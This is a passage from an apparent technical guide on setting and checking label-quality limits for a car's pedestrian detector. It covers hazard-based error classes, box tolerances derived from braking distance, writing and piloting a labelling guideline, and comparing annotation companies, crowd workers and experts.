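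In general, the true share of people the model misses can exceed the measured share by at most the share the labellers missed. The carmaker can therefore decide how much hidden error its safety case allows and limit the share of people the labellers miss to that amount.

KITTI shows how much a comparison of detectors can be distorted when training and test labels share the same labelling habits. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled KITTI and three other image datasets, aiming to box every visible object, and found that missing boxes were the most common error. They scored detectors from 0 to 100 using a stricter form of average precision. RT-DETR, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 against the original test labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general model that detects objects named in a text prompt,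 rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of its apparent false alarms were real objects that the original labels had missed.

Much of this was due to labelling policy rather than carelessness, because KITTI marks some regions as "don't care" and the new labels include the objects in them. But the new labels reversed the ranking of the two models, so a developer who needed to find every visible object would have chosen the wrong one from the original scores alone.

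A team can estimate how sensitive its test is to label errors by adding errors to the labels on purpose. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports such an experiment on Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. The researchers treated the original validation boxes as correct, added random errors of the size they had found in selected sequences, and scored the same detector again. They expect similar errors in training boxes to reduce a detector's performance on the road by a similar amount.

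### From hazards to a list of label errors

The limits should be tightest for label errors that can hurt someone, so the carmaker needs to list the possible errors and link each to a hazard. The vehicle AI specification likewise requires developers to be able to trace dataset requirements to the safety requirements for the AI system. Hawkins (2025) quotes this requirement in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example published by the British standards body BSI.

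Research on labelling offers a starting point for the list. Chan and colleagues sorted the errors they saw in driving datasets into missing boxes, boxes with no object, boxes that fit badly, and boxes that include hidden parts, which are errors only if the policy asks for the visible part. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) uses the broader headings of completeness, accuracy and consistency. It also counts a missing feedback loop as an error, because the same mistakes recur without one. This is a fault in the process, so a percentage limit on label errors won't fix it.

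The carmaker can borrow methods from safety engineering to find errors that nobody has listed yet. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes four such methods and how they apply to datasets. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team takes each part of a design and applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For a pedestrian's box, "no" gives a missing box, "less" gives a box that cuts off the legs, and "wrong" gives a box around a statue. Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and works backwards. A car may hit a pedestrian because the detector missed the person, found them too late, or placed them at the wrong distance or outside the car's path. A particular kind of label error can contribute to each of these failures.

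Crash records help in choosing situations. *Safety-driven data labelling platform to enable safe and responsible AI* (Yu, Scheidegger and Bakker, 2021) describes labelling guidelines for a Swedish project, based on an accident database, road-safety crash analyses, and the test scenarios that the European and US consumer programmes use to rate new cars. A carmaker that relies on its own recordings will mostly see uneventful driving, and may not think of a person who has fallen off a bicycle. However, crash records contain little about accidents that only an automatic system would cause.

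The carmaker in the example then sorts the errors into three classes:

- **Class A:** the car could hit someone it should have braked for.
- **Class B:** harm is possible but less likely or less severe.
- **Class C:** the hazard analysis finds no link to harm.

Errors in classes A and B are critical label errors. A box with no person in it belongs in class B because it can teach a detector to mistake shadows for people. The vehicle may then brake unnecessarily, and the driver behind may not react in time. Hawkins treats false detections of stop signs as a safety concern for the same reason.

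### How far off a box may be

For boxes, the carmaker also has to set how far an edge can be from its correct position before it counts as an error. It can derive this limit from the braking distance.

At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres per second. If it takes half a second to start braking and then slows by 8 metres per second every second, a reasonable figure for a dry road, it travels 6.9 metres before braking and 12.1 metres while braking, or 19 metres in all. If the system brakes when it estimates that a person is 24 metres away, it has a 5-metre margin for slopes, worn tyres, the detector's own mistakes and errors learned from the labels. The carmaker allots 1 metre of that margin to label errors.

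The camera in the example estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box. It has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and is 1.4 metres above the ground, so the feet of someone 24 metres away appear 58 pixels below the horizon, and an error of one pixel changes the estimate by about 0.4 metres. The 1-metre allowance therefore lets the bottom edge be about 2 pixels too high at that distance, about 13 pixels at 10 metres, and less than one pixel at 40 metres.

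A fixed tolerance in pixels, such as the 3 pixels that Chan and colleagues used, is therefore too strict for people close to the car and too loose for people far away. Chan and colleagues noted that on the smallest boxes they allowed, 15 pixels square, a 3-pixel error could make the box 44% larger than the vehicle.

The direction of an error matters too. If the bottom edge is too high, the system overestimates the person's distance and brakes late. If the edge is 6 pixels too low, the car brakes nearly 3 metres early, which is usually harmless. The tolerance for the side edges can be looser, because they only determine whether the person is in the car's path. At 24 metres, a sideways error of 10 pixels is 24 centimetres.

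These tolerances apply differently to training and test boxes. If labellers put the bottom edge 4 pixels too high as often as 4 pixels too low, the errors largely cancel out in training, but the detector will reproduce a constant error of 2 pixels. For training boxes, the carmaker should therefore limit the average offset strictly and the scatter less strictly. In testing, scatter also does harm because it makes the detector look less accurate than it is. If the detector's position errors have a standard deviation of 3 pixels and the labellers' independent errors have one of 4, the measured errors will have a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the square root of 3² + 4².

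The calculation can also show that a plan won't work. At 80 km/h the same car needs 42 metres to stop, and at that distance one pixel corresponds to about 1.3 metres, so no labeller can meet a 1-metre tolerance by eye. The carmaker would have to position the boxes with lidar, and probably measure distance in the finished car with something other than a single camera.

Instead of setting pixel tolerances, Yu and colleagues proposed scoring a vision system by how closely the collision warnings calculated from its bounding boxes match those calculated from the cars' precise positions. Professional drivers acted out 164 scenarios on a test track, some leading up to a crash and others passing safely. On a straight rural road, the precise positions allowed an early warning about 100 metres before the cars met and an urgent one at about 40 metres. A carmaker can apply the same idea to labels by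 moving a box to the edge of its tolerance and checking whether the car would still brake in time.

In heart ultrasound, a comparable quantity is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Doctors often treat about 50% as the lower end of normal. If the ventricle were a sphere whose radius shrank from 25 to 20 millimetres, the ejection fraction would be 48.8%. If labellers consistently drew the outline 1 millimetre too far in, the measured value would be 50.4%, and a patient just below 50% would appear just above it. Random errors of 1 millimetre along the outline would mostly cancel out.

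### Limits for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the hazard analysis allows the detector to miss at most 2% of the people within 40 metres. If a person in the test set has no box, the test won't count it as a miss when the detector fails to find them. The measured miss rate could therefore be too low by up to the share of people without boxes, so the carmaker limits that share to a tenth of the allowance, or 0.2%. The other limits in the table come from similar reasoning, though some rely more on judgement than others.

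| Label error | Possible result | Class | Limit in training set | Limit in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No box for a person within 40 m | The car does not brake | A | 2% of people | 0.2% of people |
| No box for a member of a rare group within 40 m | The car does not brake for anyone in the group | A | 2% of each group | None after two people have checked every item |
| Bottom edge too high by more than the 1 m allowance | The car brakes late | A | 5% of boxes, and an average offset below 1 pixel at 24 m | 1% of boxes |
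| Box with no person in it | The car brakes for nothing, and another car hits it from behind | B | 2% of boxes | 0.5% of boxes |
| Side edge off by more than 25 cm | The car misjudges whether the person is in its path | B | 5% of boxes | 2% of boxes |
| Wrong group tag, such as "walking" for a wheelchair user | Braking is unaffected, but results for the group are unreliable | C | 5% of each group | 1% of each group |
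| No box for a person beyond 40 m | None at 50 km/h | C | 10% of people | 10% of people |

The second row is needed because an overall limit does little to protect a small group. If 100 of the 10,000 people in the test set use wheelchairs, the 0.2% limit allows 20 missing boxes, and all 20 could belong to wheelchair users. A percentage is of little use for such a small group, because one missing box is already 1%, so it is simpler to check all 100. Showing that a whole batch of labels meets the 0.2% limit, by contrast, takes a large sample.

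The training limits assume that the errors are scattered. If a reviewer finds that most of the missing boxes belong to people carrying umbrellas, the carmaker should reject the batch even if only 1% of people lack a box. Reviewers therefore need to look at what the errors have in common as well as count them.

The carmaker should use the test limits for the validation set. If enough people in it lack boxes, developers will raise the confidence threshold to remove correct detections that were counted as false alarms, and the detector will miss more people.

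### Requirements for a driverless train

The carmaker isn't the first to need such criteria. The study of a driverless regional train by Schnitzer and colleagues has a set of "verifiable requirements" for label accuracy, each of which a developer can either meet or fail. The model in question marks the pixels of a camera image that show railway track. There are five requirements:

1. The labelling process follows established quality assurance guidelines.
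2. Labellers pass a test of their knowledge of the guideline.
3. A human inspector reviews more than *x*% of the labels.
4. Inaccurate training labels change the model's performance by no more than a threshold, *ε*.
5. A program estimates the label accuracy of each image, and a person corrects or excludes every image that falls below a set score.

The first two requirements concern the process. One reason the study gives for a precise definition is that one labeller might mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track. The third requirement is weaker than it looks because it sets how many labels must be reviewed but doesn't limit the number of errors. A developer could meet it by having inspectors review 30% of the labels and correct any errors they found, however many there were. The other 70% would still contain errors at the original rate.

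The fourth is a sensitivity test. The developers copy a dataset with accurate labels and damage the copy's labels in a controlled way. They train the same type of model on each version, with the same settings, and compare the two models on a separate test set with accurate labels. The difference in performance shows how much that kind of damage matters. For the track model, they measure performance by the average overlap between the predicted and the labelled track.

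Schnitzer and colleagues do not fix values for *x*, *ε* or the score for excluding images, because the right values depend on the application. They say a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application should set such thresholds, and they list choosing the values as future research.

The carmaker can derive *ε* from its hazard analysis, then use the test to set a limit on label errors as well as to give a pass or fail. Suppose a detector trained on carefully checked labels finds 98.8% of people within 40 metres. The requirement is 98%, which leaves a margin of 0.8 points, and the carmaker allows label errors to take up 0.3 points of it. It then retrains the detector with 1%, 2% and 4% of the boxes removed at random. If the detection rate falls by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 points respectively, 2% is the highest level tested that stays within the allowance, so it becomes the limit for missing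 boxes in the training set.

Two training runs on identical labels can give slightly different detectors, and with 10,000 people in the test set, chance alone can move a rate of 98.8% by about 0.2 points either way. The carmaker would need several runs at each level and a larger test set to trust a difference of 0.3 points. It also has to guess what kind of damage to simulate. If it removes boxes at random, it will learn little about what happens when labellers keep missing the same kind of person.

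An overall *ε* can also hide the worst outcome. If the carmaker removes the boxes of all wheelchair users, who are 1% of the people, the overall detection rate will fall by at most about 1 point, so a developer who had set *ε* at 1 point would still meet the requirement. The requirement should apply separately to each group in the hazard analysis.

### The stop-sign case

Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a stop sign detector and goes further in deriving numbers from the hazard. The derivation starts with the acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, taken from the vehicle's safety analysis. It then accounts for how many signs a car meets, how many images it gets of each, and how far away it has to see a sign to stop comfortably in the worst conditions. The three resulting safety requirements are that the detector must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of images, rarely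 report a sign that isn't there, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins combines these into one requirement for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This threshold needs careful justification, because two models can reach it with different mixtures of missed signs and false alarms. Position raises a similar problem, because the score measures overlap between boxes in pixels, while the safety requirement is in metres. Hawkins would show that any box that fails on overlap also fails the distance requirement, but the safety case needs the converse, that any box more than 1.2 metres off also fails on overlap.

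The one example requirement for the labels is that each box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. The developers show that the labels meet this requirement by training all the labelling staff and checking random samples of the boxes. The example doesn't set a maximum share of wrong boxes, so the series of linked numbers that began with missed signs per 1,000 miles ends just before the labels.

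The rule for missed objects can give a numerical limit on how many objects labellers may overlook. If a detector must find at least 95% of all stop signs, and labellers overlook 1% of the signs in the test images, the detector could have missed all of those too. It would then have to find about 96% of the labelled signs to show that it meets the requirement. If labellers overlook 5%, it would have to find every labelled sign. Above 5%, even a perfect score on the labelled signs would not be enough.

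In the stop-sign case, people who had no part in developing the model create the data for the final check, a safeguard that the train study's five requirements lack. This should reduce the errors that the model and the test labels have in common (*c* in the formula). It doesn't help with errors that come from shared instructions, such as the definition of a pedestrian as "a person on foot".

### The objection that the numbers are arbitrary

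An engineer could reasonably ask why the limit for missing boxes is 0.2% and not 0.1% or 0.5%. For *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies, who described difficulty in writing annotation specifications and putting numbers on quality requirements. The researchers add that it is hard to connect label quality to model quality, and model quality to the quality of the function in the car.

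The objection is justified for some thresholds. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of a dataset requirement that a labelled pedestrian be at most 70% hidden. They propose test cases around this limit, where a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden passes and one who is 70.1% hidden fails. These cases are a good check on the software that reads the values, but a labeller looking at a person behind a parked car can't tell 70% from 75%. Chan and colleagues asked a much simpler question, whether 20% of a vehicle's side was visible. They found it subjective and estimated that about 10% of their labels were open to interpretation. The 70% limit also needs a reason connected to the hazard, because a child stepping out from behind a van is more than 70% hidden when braking would help most.

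The test limits in the carmaker's table are easier to defend. It follows from arithmetic that missing boxes can hide an equal share of missed people, and the 2% allowance comes from the hazard analysis. Setting the limit at a tenth of that allowance is a judgement, but anyone who prefers a fifth can see that it would allow 0.4 percentage points of possible hidden error instead of 0.2. The hazard analysis also contains estimates, and a precise limit on labels doesn't make them more accurate.

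The training limits are less well supported, because Schnitzer and colleagues describe the exact effect of wrong labels on a neural network as an open problem, and the results of a sensitivity test on one detector may not hold for another. In the Warwick experiment by Chan and colleagues, deleting the same boxes helped one type of detector and harmed another. The carmaker should treat these limits as provisional and repeat the test when it changes the model.

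A numerical limit can also create false confidence, as Schnitzer and colleagues warn. A supplier that has met a 2% limit may stop checking which labels are wrong, so ranking errors by severity probably matters more than setting exact limits. A missing box for a person in front of the car is worse than a missing box for someone 100 metres away, whether the limit is 0.2% or 0.5%.

The carmaker should write down its limits, and the reasons for them, before it orders the labels. If 0.6% of the people in the finished test set lack boxes, there will be pressure to accept that figure. With the reasons on record, anyone who wants to relax the limit has to explain why the safety case still holds with three times as much hidden error.

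## Writing and testing the labelling guideline

A limit of 0.2% missing boxes means little if labellers disagree about who should have a box. In the labelling guideline, the carmaker turns the label target into instructions that a labeller can apply within seconds to a picture of a busy street. A first version for the pedestrian detector could look like this:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The car brakes for the kinds of people you box. If you leave someone out, it may not brake for people like them. |
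| Who gets a box | Anyone the car could hit, whether walking, sitting, lying, riding or using a wheelchair. Not people inside vehicles. |
| Tags | How the person is moving: on foot, riding or in a wheelchair. |
| Hidden parts | Box the whole body and estimate the hidden part, as long as you can see some of the person in the image. |
| Minimum size | None within 40 metres. Beyond that, box anyone at least 15 pixels high. |
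| Groups | One box per person, even if the boxes overlap. |
| Reflections and pictures | No box for reflections, posters, statues or shop dummies. If you are unsure, check whether the lidar shows a solid body there. |
| "Cannot tell" | Only if the image, the video and the lidar leave you unsure whether this is a person. If you are sure it's a person but can't see the outline, draw your best estimate. |
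| Questions | Send the image to the project's question list. The carmaker's safety team answers within two days. |
| Version | Number, date, changes, and the first batch that follows them. |

A minimum size in pixels is easy to apply but can exclude people who should be labelled. With the example's camera, a child one metre tall is 25 pixels high at 40 metres, while someone lying in the road at the same distance is about 8 pixels high. A 25-pixel minimum would include the child but not the person lying down. The carmaker therefore sets no minimum size within 40 metres, and labellers can read the distance from the lidar data.

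The guideline needs a written rule for labelling groups, even if the rule seems obvious. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, shows an image from a public cyclist dataset in which a rider and her passenger share one box. In other images from that dataset, labellers boxed a rider who hardly stands out from the background but left out riders in plain view. The labelling company Scale AI's documentation requires separate labels for adults holding hands.

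Labellers can use "cannot tell" to skip hard images, so the guideline needs to define when it is allowed. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked labellers whether a route planned by self-driving software was more dangerous than the one an expert driver took. The instructions reserved "Not Sure" for cases where labellers could not answer reliably because the future was uncertain, the expert made an unexplained move or the route was badly drawn.

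### Three datasets, three definitions

Developers often start from public datasets and so inherit someone else's labelling guideline. The table compares three of these datasets: Waymo Open, from the robotaxi company Waymo; nuScenes, recorded in the US and Singapore; and the older KITTI. The Waymo entries come from the company's *Perception* page, the nuScenes entries from the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), and the KITTI entries from *Step 4*, a tutorial by the software company Voxel51 on labelling with KITTI's classes.

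| | Waymo Open | nuScenes | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on foot | Pedestrian | Adult, child, construction worker and police officer, merged into "pedestrian" for the detection task | Pedestrian if standing or walking, "Person_sitting" if seated |
| People on bicycles | Cyclist | Bicycle, with or without a rider | Cyclist |
| Wheelchairs | No separate class | Separate class, left out of the detection task | No separate class |
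| Areas or objects without individual labels | "No Label Zones", such as the far side of a highway | Bicycles in racks | "Don't care" regions |

A detector trained on Waymo's boxes learns to find cyclists, while one trained on the nuScenes detection classes learns to find bicycles, which may have no rider. According to documentation from the tool vendor Supervisely, nuScenes records whether a bicycle has a rider as an attribute, which can change while the class stays the same. A carmaker that wanted its cars to brake for cyclists would have to train the detector on that attribute too.

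Mixing parked and ridden bicycles also affects the scores. PointPillars, a lidar detector, had an average precision of about 1% for bicycles on nuScenes. When the researchers counted only boxes on roads and pavements, the figure rose to 30%, probably because bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked and partly hidden.

The nuScenes team dropped wheelchairs from the detection task because it removed or merged classes with fewer than 10,000 boxes. The *data card nuScenes* lists 503 labels for wheelchairs and 208,240 for adults. Dropping wheelchairs was reasonable for a research contest, where a score based on so few examples would be unreliable. But a carmaker that trained on the contest's classes would repeat the mistake in the running example, even though labellers had drawn boxes around the wheelchairs.

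Waymo's camera boxes cover only the visible part of a person, so a carmaker that trained a model on them would risk the distance error described in the parked-car example.

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) reports that a detector moved from one dataset to another can lose accuracy because the datasets' definitions differ, even if their locations and sensors are similar. For example, Argoverse labels Ford F-Series pickups as cars, while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks. Before comparing detectors, the researchers had to sort the vehicle classes of four datasets into KITTI's categories.

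Anyone who reuses public data should therefore read the original labelling instructions. *nuScenes* published its instructions, as did *Mixed Signals* (2025), a more recent driving dataset.

### Example images and longer text

The best evidence on how to write instructions comes from surgery. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, had people outline medical instruments in 234 frames from videos of keyhole operations. The labellers were 156 employees of four labelling companies and 708 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each labeller saw one of three versions of the instructions:

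- a minimal text of 168 words, with common cases only
- an extended text of 446 words, with counterexamples and uncommon cases
- the extended text with annotated pictures, which had 961 words in all

Each of the five providers labelled every frame four times with each version, which gave 14,040 labelled images. The researchers counted a severe error when the label for an instrument had no overlap with the reference outline.

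The extended text had no significant effect. Adding pictures reduced severe errors at all five providers, by 14% to 52% compared with the extended text. The odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times those with the minimal text. Most of the improvement was on difficult images, such as those with poor light or crossing instruments. Once labellers had found an instrument, their outlines were no more accurate with pictures than without. Example images should therefore help the carmaker more with missing boxes than with badly placed edges.

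The experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of pictures from that of text, because the version with pictures also had more than twice as much text as the extended one and covered rare cases. All providers also received the versions in the same order, although with different labellers and at least ten days between versions. Text alone still can't easily explain the result, since going from 168 to 446 words hadn't helped. The researchers used only one dataset, partly because companies might have recognised a repeat of the experiment.

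The best version in these results was also the longest, which complicates the usual case for short guidelines. A data scientist told Saeeda and colleagues that wanting concise guidelines that cover every detail is "contradictory". A perception expert at a labelling company told them that complexity increases errors even when the data are perfect.

If a guideline leaves out a case, labellers decide it by habit, and a shared habit produces a systematic label error. But few labellers will remember a rule on page 60 of an 80-page guideline when they need it. The surgical experiment provides little evidence about how well labellers remember a guideline, because each company employee labelled only 72 images, whereas a driving project can last for months.

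The carmaker probably needs both a short version of the guideline and a complete one. Labellers could memorise a single page covering who gets a box, where its bottom edge goes and when to ask for help. A searchable casebook would hold everything else, with pictures of each case and of examples that nearly fit it but don't. Some of the people Saeeda and colleagues interviewed recommended putting examples and tooltips in the labelling tool, so that labellers don't have to search for them.

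Deleting exceptions is a riskier way to shorten rules. *General Hazard Detection* (Ng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) turned safety regulations into rules for judging photographs and removed clauses with "except" or "unless", so that people and models would interpret each rule in only one way. This makes labels more consistent, but the shortened rule can differ from the law. If drivers must stop at a red light unless a police officer waves them through, a labeller using the shortened rule would wrongly record a violation when a driver obeys the officer. The carmaker can keep such an exception as a separate rule with its own picture.

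### How rules reach the labeller

Companies in the interview study typically define annotation requirements with labellers and domain experts and record them in version-controlled guidelines, but the process is often less orderly in practice. A researcher at a supplier called it "mostly" ad hoc and said it evolves alongside data collection. Labelling teams often have to adapt to mid-project changes without new documents or training. A quality expert at a labelling company described supervisors changing a label because they interpreted the requirement differently from the labeller. Unless the supervisor explains the change, the labeller will keep using the old interpretation.

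Labellers who don't know the purpose of their work can apply the rules only to the cases the rules name. Suppose the guideline mentions wheelchairs but not mobility scooters. A labeller who knows only the rule may decide that a mobility scooter is a vehicle and its user is "inside" it. If the guideline also explains that the car brakes for the people in the boxes, the labeller has a reason to ask. However, labellers who reason from the purpose can reach different answers. The carmaker can tell them to use the purpose to spot gaps in the guideline and let the safety team decide how to fill them.

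The interviewees were mostly engineers, researchers and quality experts, and none is listed as a labeller. Rädsch and colleagues surveyed 298 professional labellers, who named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of difficulty concentrating (50%) and poor input data (45%). Labellers may find it easier to blame the client's instructions than their own attention, but the interviewees also reported problems with unclear rules.

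Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) propose a format for passing requirements down the supply chain in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*. It combines a "negotiation card" with a template for individual rules. On the card, the companies agree on the system's purpose, the conditions it has to work in, legal constraints, classes and tools, quality checks, and who may change the guideline. Each rule in the template states a trigger, a context and an action. For example, if something hides a pedestrian's legs in a city street, the labeller draws a box around the full estimated body. The template also has fields for the reason, a test of whether labellers followed the rule, a picture, and a link back to the card.

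Linking each rule to the card gives the labeller the reason for the rule and exposes any rule that serves no agreed purpose. The card can also specify which images to label. In the researchers' example of an emergency braking system, at least 10% of the road users in the images must be in wheelchairs and 15% on e-scooters.

No one has yet shown that labellers make fewer errors with DARS. Peng and colleagues wrote out the braking example and compared the format with an existing catalogue of labelling errors. By their own assessment, the card addresses 29 of the 44 root causes and the template 18. They also report positive informal feedback from industry partners and plan to try the format in real projects.

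The example has gaps that a trial might have found. It defines a pedestrian as a live person "on foot", meaning walking, running or standing, and a rider as someone on a vehicle such as a bike, e-scooter or skateboard. Neither definition covers a person who has fallen in the road. Wheelchair users count as riders, but a labeller would have to find this in a separate rule because the definition of a rider doesn't mention wheelchairs.

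### Pilot rounds

People who write a guideline are poor judges of its clarity. In the route-comparison study by Sun and colleagues, three of the five labellers were researchers on the project, and they labelled more consistently than the two outsiders, who had trouble working out from the drawn routes how the car would move. Five people are too few for firm conclusions, but a carmaker should pilot its guideline with people who did not help write it.

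Suppose the supplier selects 200 images, half at random and half showing people from the hazard analysis, such as road workers and people on the ground. The pilot could then run as follows:

1. Six of the contractor's labellers label all the images independently. Nobody answers their questions, but they write down each doubt.
2. Two senior reviewers label the same images by the reference standard.
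3. The supplier lists every image on which the labellers differ from one another or from the reviewers, and finds out why.
4. The guideline's owner rewrites the rules that caused disputes and gives the text a new version number.
5. The supplier repeats the exercise with new images and at least three new labellers, because those who took part before may remember the discussion instead of reading the rule.

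In the third step, the supplier should add or rewrite a rule only if it was missing or ambiguous. If one labeller overlooked a clear rule, the supplier should provide training or a better picture. If the image doesn't show enough to decide, the answer is "cannot tell". The comparison with senior reviewers is needed because an agreement statistic such as kappa can't reveal a mistake that all six labellers share.

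The supplier should also decide in advance when to stop the pilot. A reasonable rule is to stop after two consecutive rounds on the same version in which nobody finds a new wording dispute that could lead to a critical label error. If each round contains 300 randomly chosen people and a dispute affects 1% of people, the chance that it appears in neither round is 0.2% (0.99 to the power of 600). For a dispute that affects one person in a thousand, the chance is 55%, so the question list has to stay open after the pilot.

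Four such rounds mean 4,800 labelled images that the supplier may never use for training. The expense is easier to defend because a data scientist in the interview study estimated that correcting errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as proper labelling would have.

### A person pushing a bicycle

Suppose version 0.1 of the guideline contains the sentence "Box cyclists together with their bicycles and tag them as riding." In the first round, 40 images show someone pushing a bicycle, and the labellers disagree on 22 of them. Some treat anyone with a bicycle as a cyclist, while others box only the person and use the tag "on foot".

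If the front wheel is 80 centimetres ahead of the person, including it moves the side edge of the box by that distance, which is 33 pixels at 24 metres and more than three times the carmaker's tolerance of 25 centimetres. The tag has no effect on braking in the carmaker's system, but it would if the supplier used it to predict movement, and the carmaker would then have to treat a wrong tag as a critical label error. In nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres per second and moving bicycles average 4. At those speeds, a pedestrian covers 2.6 metres in two seconds and a bicycle covers 8, a difference that can decide whether the software expects someone to reach the car's lane.

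Version 0.2 reads: "A person pushing a bicycle is on foot. Box the person without the bicycle." Peng and colleagues choose the same class in their example. Disputes fall to 9 in 40 new images. The remaining disputes involve a woman standing astride her bicycle at a red light, a boy scooting along with one foot on a pedal, and a child sitting on a bicycle that her father is pushing. A labeller can't always tell from a still image whether someone is pushing a bicycle.

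The supplier therefore bases version 0.3 on posture. A person is riding if they are on the saddle, astride the frame or have a foot on a pedal, and anyone else with a bicycle is on foot. The woman at the red light counts as riding, which is sensible because she could set off at any moment. The child also counts as riding, although she is moving at walking pace. The supplier accepts this because it errs towards expecting fast movement and avoids another exception. Only two disputes remain, both over images too dark to show anyone's feet.

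At this point the senior reviewers compare the boxes with the lidar data and find an error that all six labellers share. The label target says that a box encloses the whole body, so the labellers have ended each rider's box at the lower shoe. If the shoe is 15 centimetres above the road and the rider is 24 metres away, the camera formula gives 26.9 metres, an error of nearly 3 metres where the carmaker allows 1. Boxes for wheelchair users have the same fault, because their feet are on a footrest. The carmaker has to correct the label target as well as the guideline, and version 1.0 reads:

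> Tag a person as "riding" if they are on the saddle, have a foot on a pedal or stand astride the frame. Tag anyone else with a bicycle as "on foot". If you can't see which it is, tag "cannot tell" and still draw the box. Give each person a separate box. Put its bottom edge where their feet, or the nearest wheel carrying them, touch the ground, because the car uses that edge to work out how far away the person is. Draw a second box around the bicycle and link it to the person.

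The second box lets developers account for a wheel that enters the lane before the person does. The standards body ASAM lists the relation between a pedestrian and a bicycle among the things developers can annotate. This extra labelling takes time, so a supplier with a small budget might limit it to bicycles within 40 metres. Pictures of the woman, the boy and the child go into the casebook. Because the wording has changed, the supplier still needs two rounds without new disputes before the main work starts.

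### Version numbers

The rules will change after the pilot too, and someone investigating a fault will need to know which rules the labellers were following. A head of research told Saeeda and colleagues that his or her team couldn't trace which annotation version had caused which problem. In the DARS example, every batch carries the version numbers of the card and the rules, and only the data team's leader can approve a change. After a major update, such as a move from 1.1 to 2.0, all active labellers have to train again.

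The carmaker needs its own definition of "major", and a practical one is any change that would make some existing labels wrong. Suppose the carmaker adds a picture of a mobility scooter to the guideline. If labellers were already boxing scooter users correctly, the new guideline is version 1.1. If they had been leaving scooter users out, it is version 2.0, and the carmaker also has to decide whether to relabel earlier batches.

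The labelling tool has to change at the same time. A testing expert at a carmaker described new requirements that the tool did not support. If the tool has no way to link two boxes, labellers can't follow version 1.0. The supplier should therefore try each new rule in the tool before announcing a date.

Training data can mix versions of the guideline for a while, if the differences are small and the supplier records them. The test set should follow a single version. If half of its boxes for cyclists end at the shoe and half at the ground, the measured distance error will depend partly on which images the labellers did first.

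## Choosing who labels: experts, contractors, crowds and machines

To apply its guideline, the carmaker could use its own safety engineers, an annotation company, anyone who signs up on a crowd platform, or a model.

| | Accuracy | Cost and speed | Confidentiality | Traceability | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | High where the task needs training, but individuals differ | Expensive and scarce | Good if the data stay in-house | Named people with known qualifications | Gold items, disputed cases, medical findings |
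| Annotation companies | Good with clear instructions | Often cheaper than they look, and able to handle large volumes | Enforceable by contract and office rules | Good if the contract requires labeller IDs | Most boxes and outlines |
| Open crowds | From useless to expert level, depending on the controls | Cheap per answer, but many answers are unusable | Poor, because anyone can join | Weak, because an account may not be one person | Short questions about images that can be made public |
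| Models | Good on common objects, poor on rare ones | Almost free, within hours | Depends on who runs the model | Complete if the team records the version and settings | Drafts and pre-training labels |

Most projects need a mixture of labellers. Almost anyone can recognise a pedestrian, so engineers shouldn't draw most of the bounding boxes. But they should label the gold items, which are images with trusted labels used to measure everyone else's accuracy.

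### Annotation companies and Mechanical Turk

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), who also tested three versions of a guideline on surgical videos, compared four annotation companies and Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Quality Assured*. They collected 57,648 labelled images from 924 labellers. They admitted only Mechanical Turk workers with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a 98% acceptance rate, which is stricter than most researchers require.

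About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for the money. The companies delivered no spam, and their share of images without a severe error was more than twice as high. They charged between 24.5% and 81.5% of the Mechanical Turk price for the same images. Prices depend on the task and the company's location, so another project could find a different ratio.

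Annotation companies usually sell internal quality assurance as part of the service. In this experiment, 34 experienced reviewers checked the labellers' images and changed whatever they thought was wrong. With the two longer versions of the instructions, review left the median Dice score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Most of the severe errors also remained after review, which matters because a median can hide large corrections to a few bad images. Labellers who had instructions with pictures did far better without review than labellers with the minimal text did with it. One likely reason review helped so little is that the reviewers worked from the same instructions as the labellers, so they could share their misunderstandings.

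Review was more likely to improve the labels on images with dark, overlapping or partly hidden instruments. The carmaker could therefore pay for review of night scenes and crowded crossings instead of every image. The more expensive companies were no better at reviewing. These results come from one surgical dataset, but they are more believable because the companies did the work as an ordinary commercial project.

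Clients normally receive only the reviewed labels. The carmaker should also ask for the original labels, with an ID for each labeller and reviewer, because comparing the two sets shows who needs training and whether the review is worth its price.

Crowds can do better when the work is split into very small questions. To relabel KITTI and three other datasets, Penquitt and colleagues first asked workers to click on every object of one class. They showed each image three times so that later workers could add objects that earlier ones had missed. Other workers drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people then chose its class. Experts searched samples of the images and estimated that the share of missing objects had fallen from 41.5% to 11.6% in KITTI and from 11.1% to 3.8% in Cityscapes. The new shares are still far above the carmaker's limit of 0.2% for test images, though they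 include small and distant objects that the limit does not cover.

More careful labelling takes longer. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), a box combined from three crowd workers' answers took 93 seconds on average, compared with 44 seconds for a box drawn directly by one worker.

### Crowds and experts on medical images

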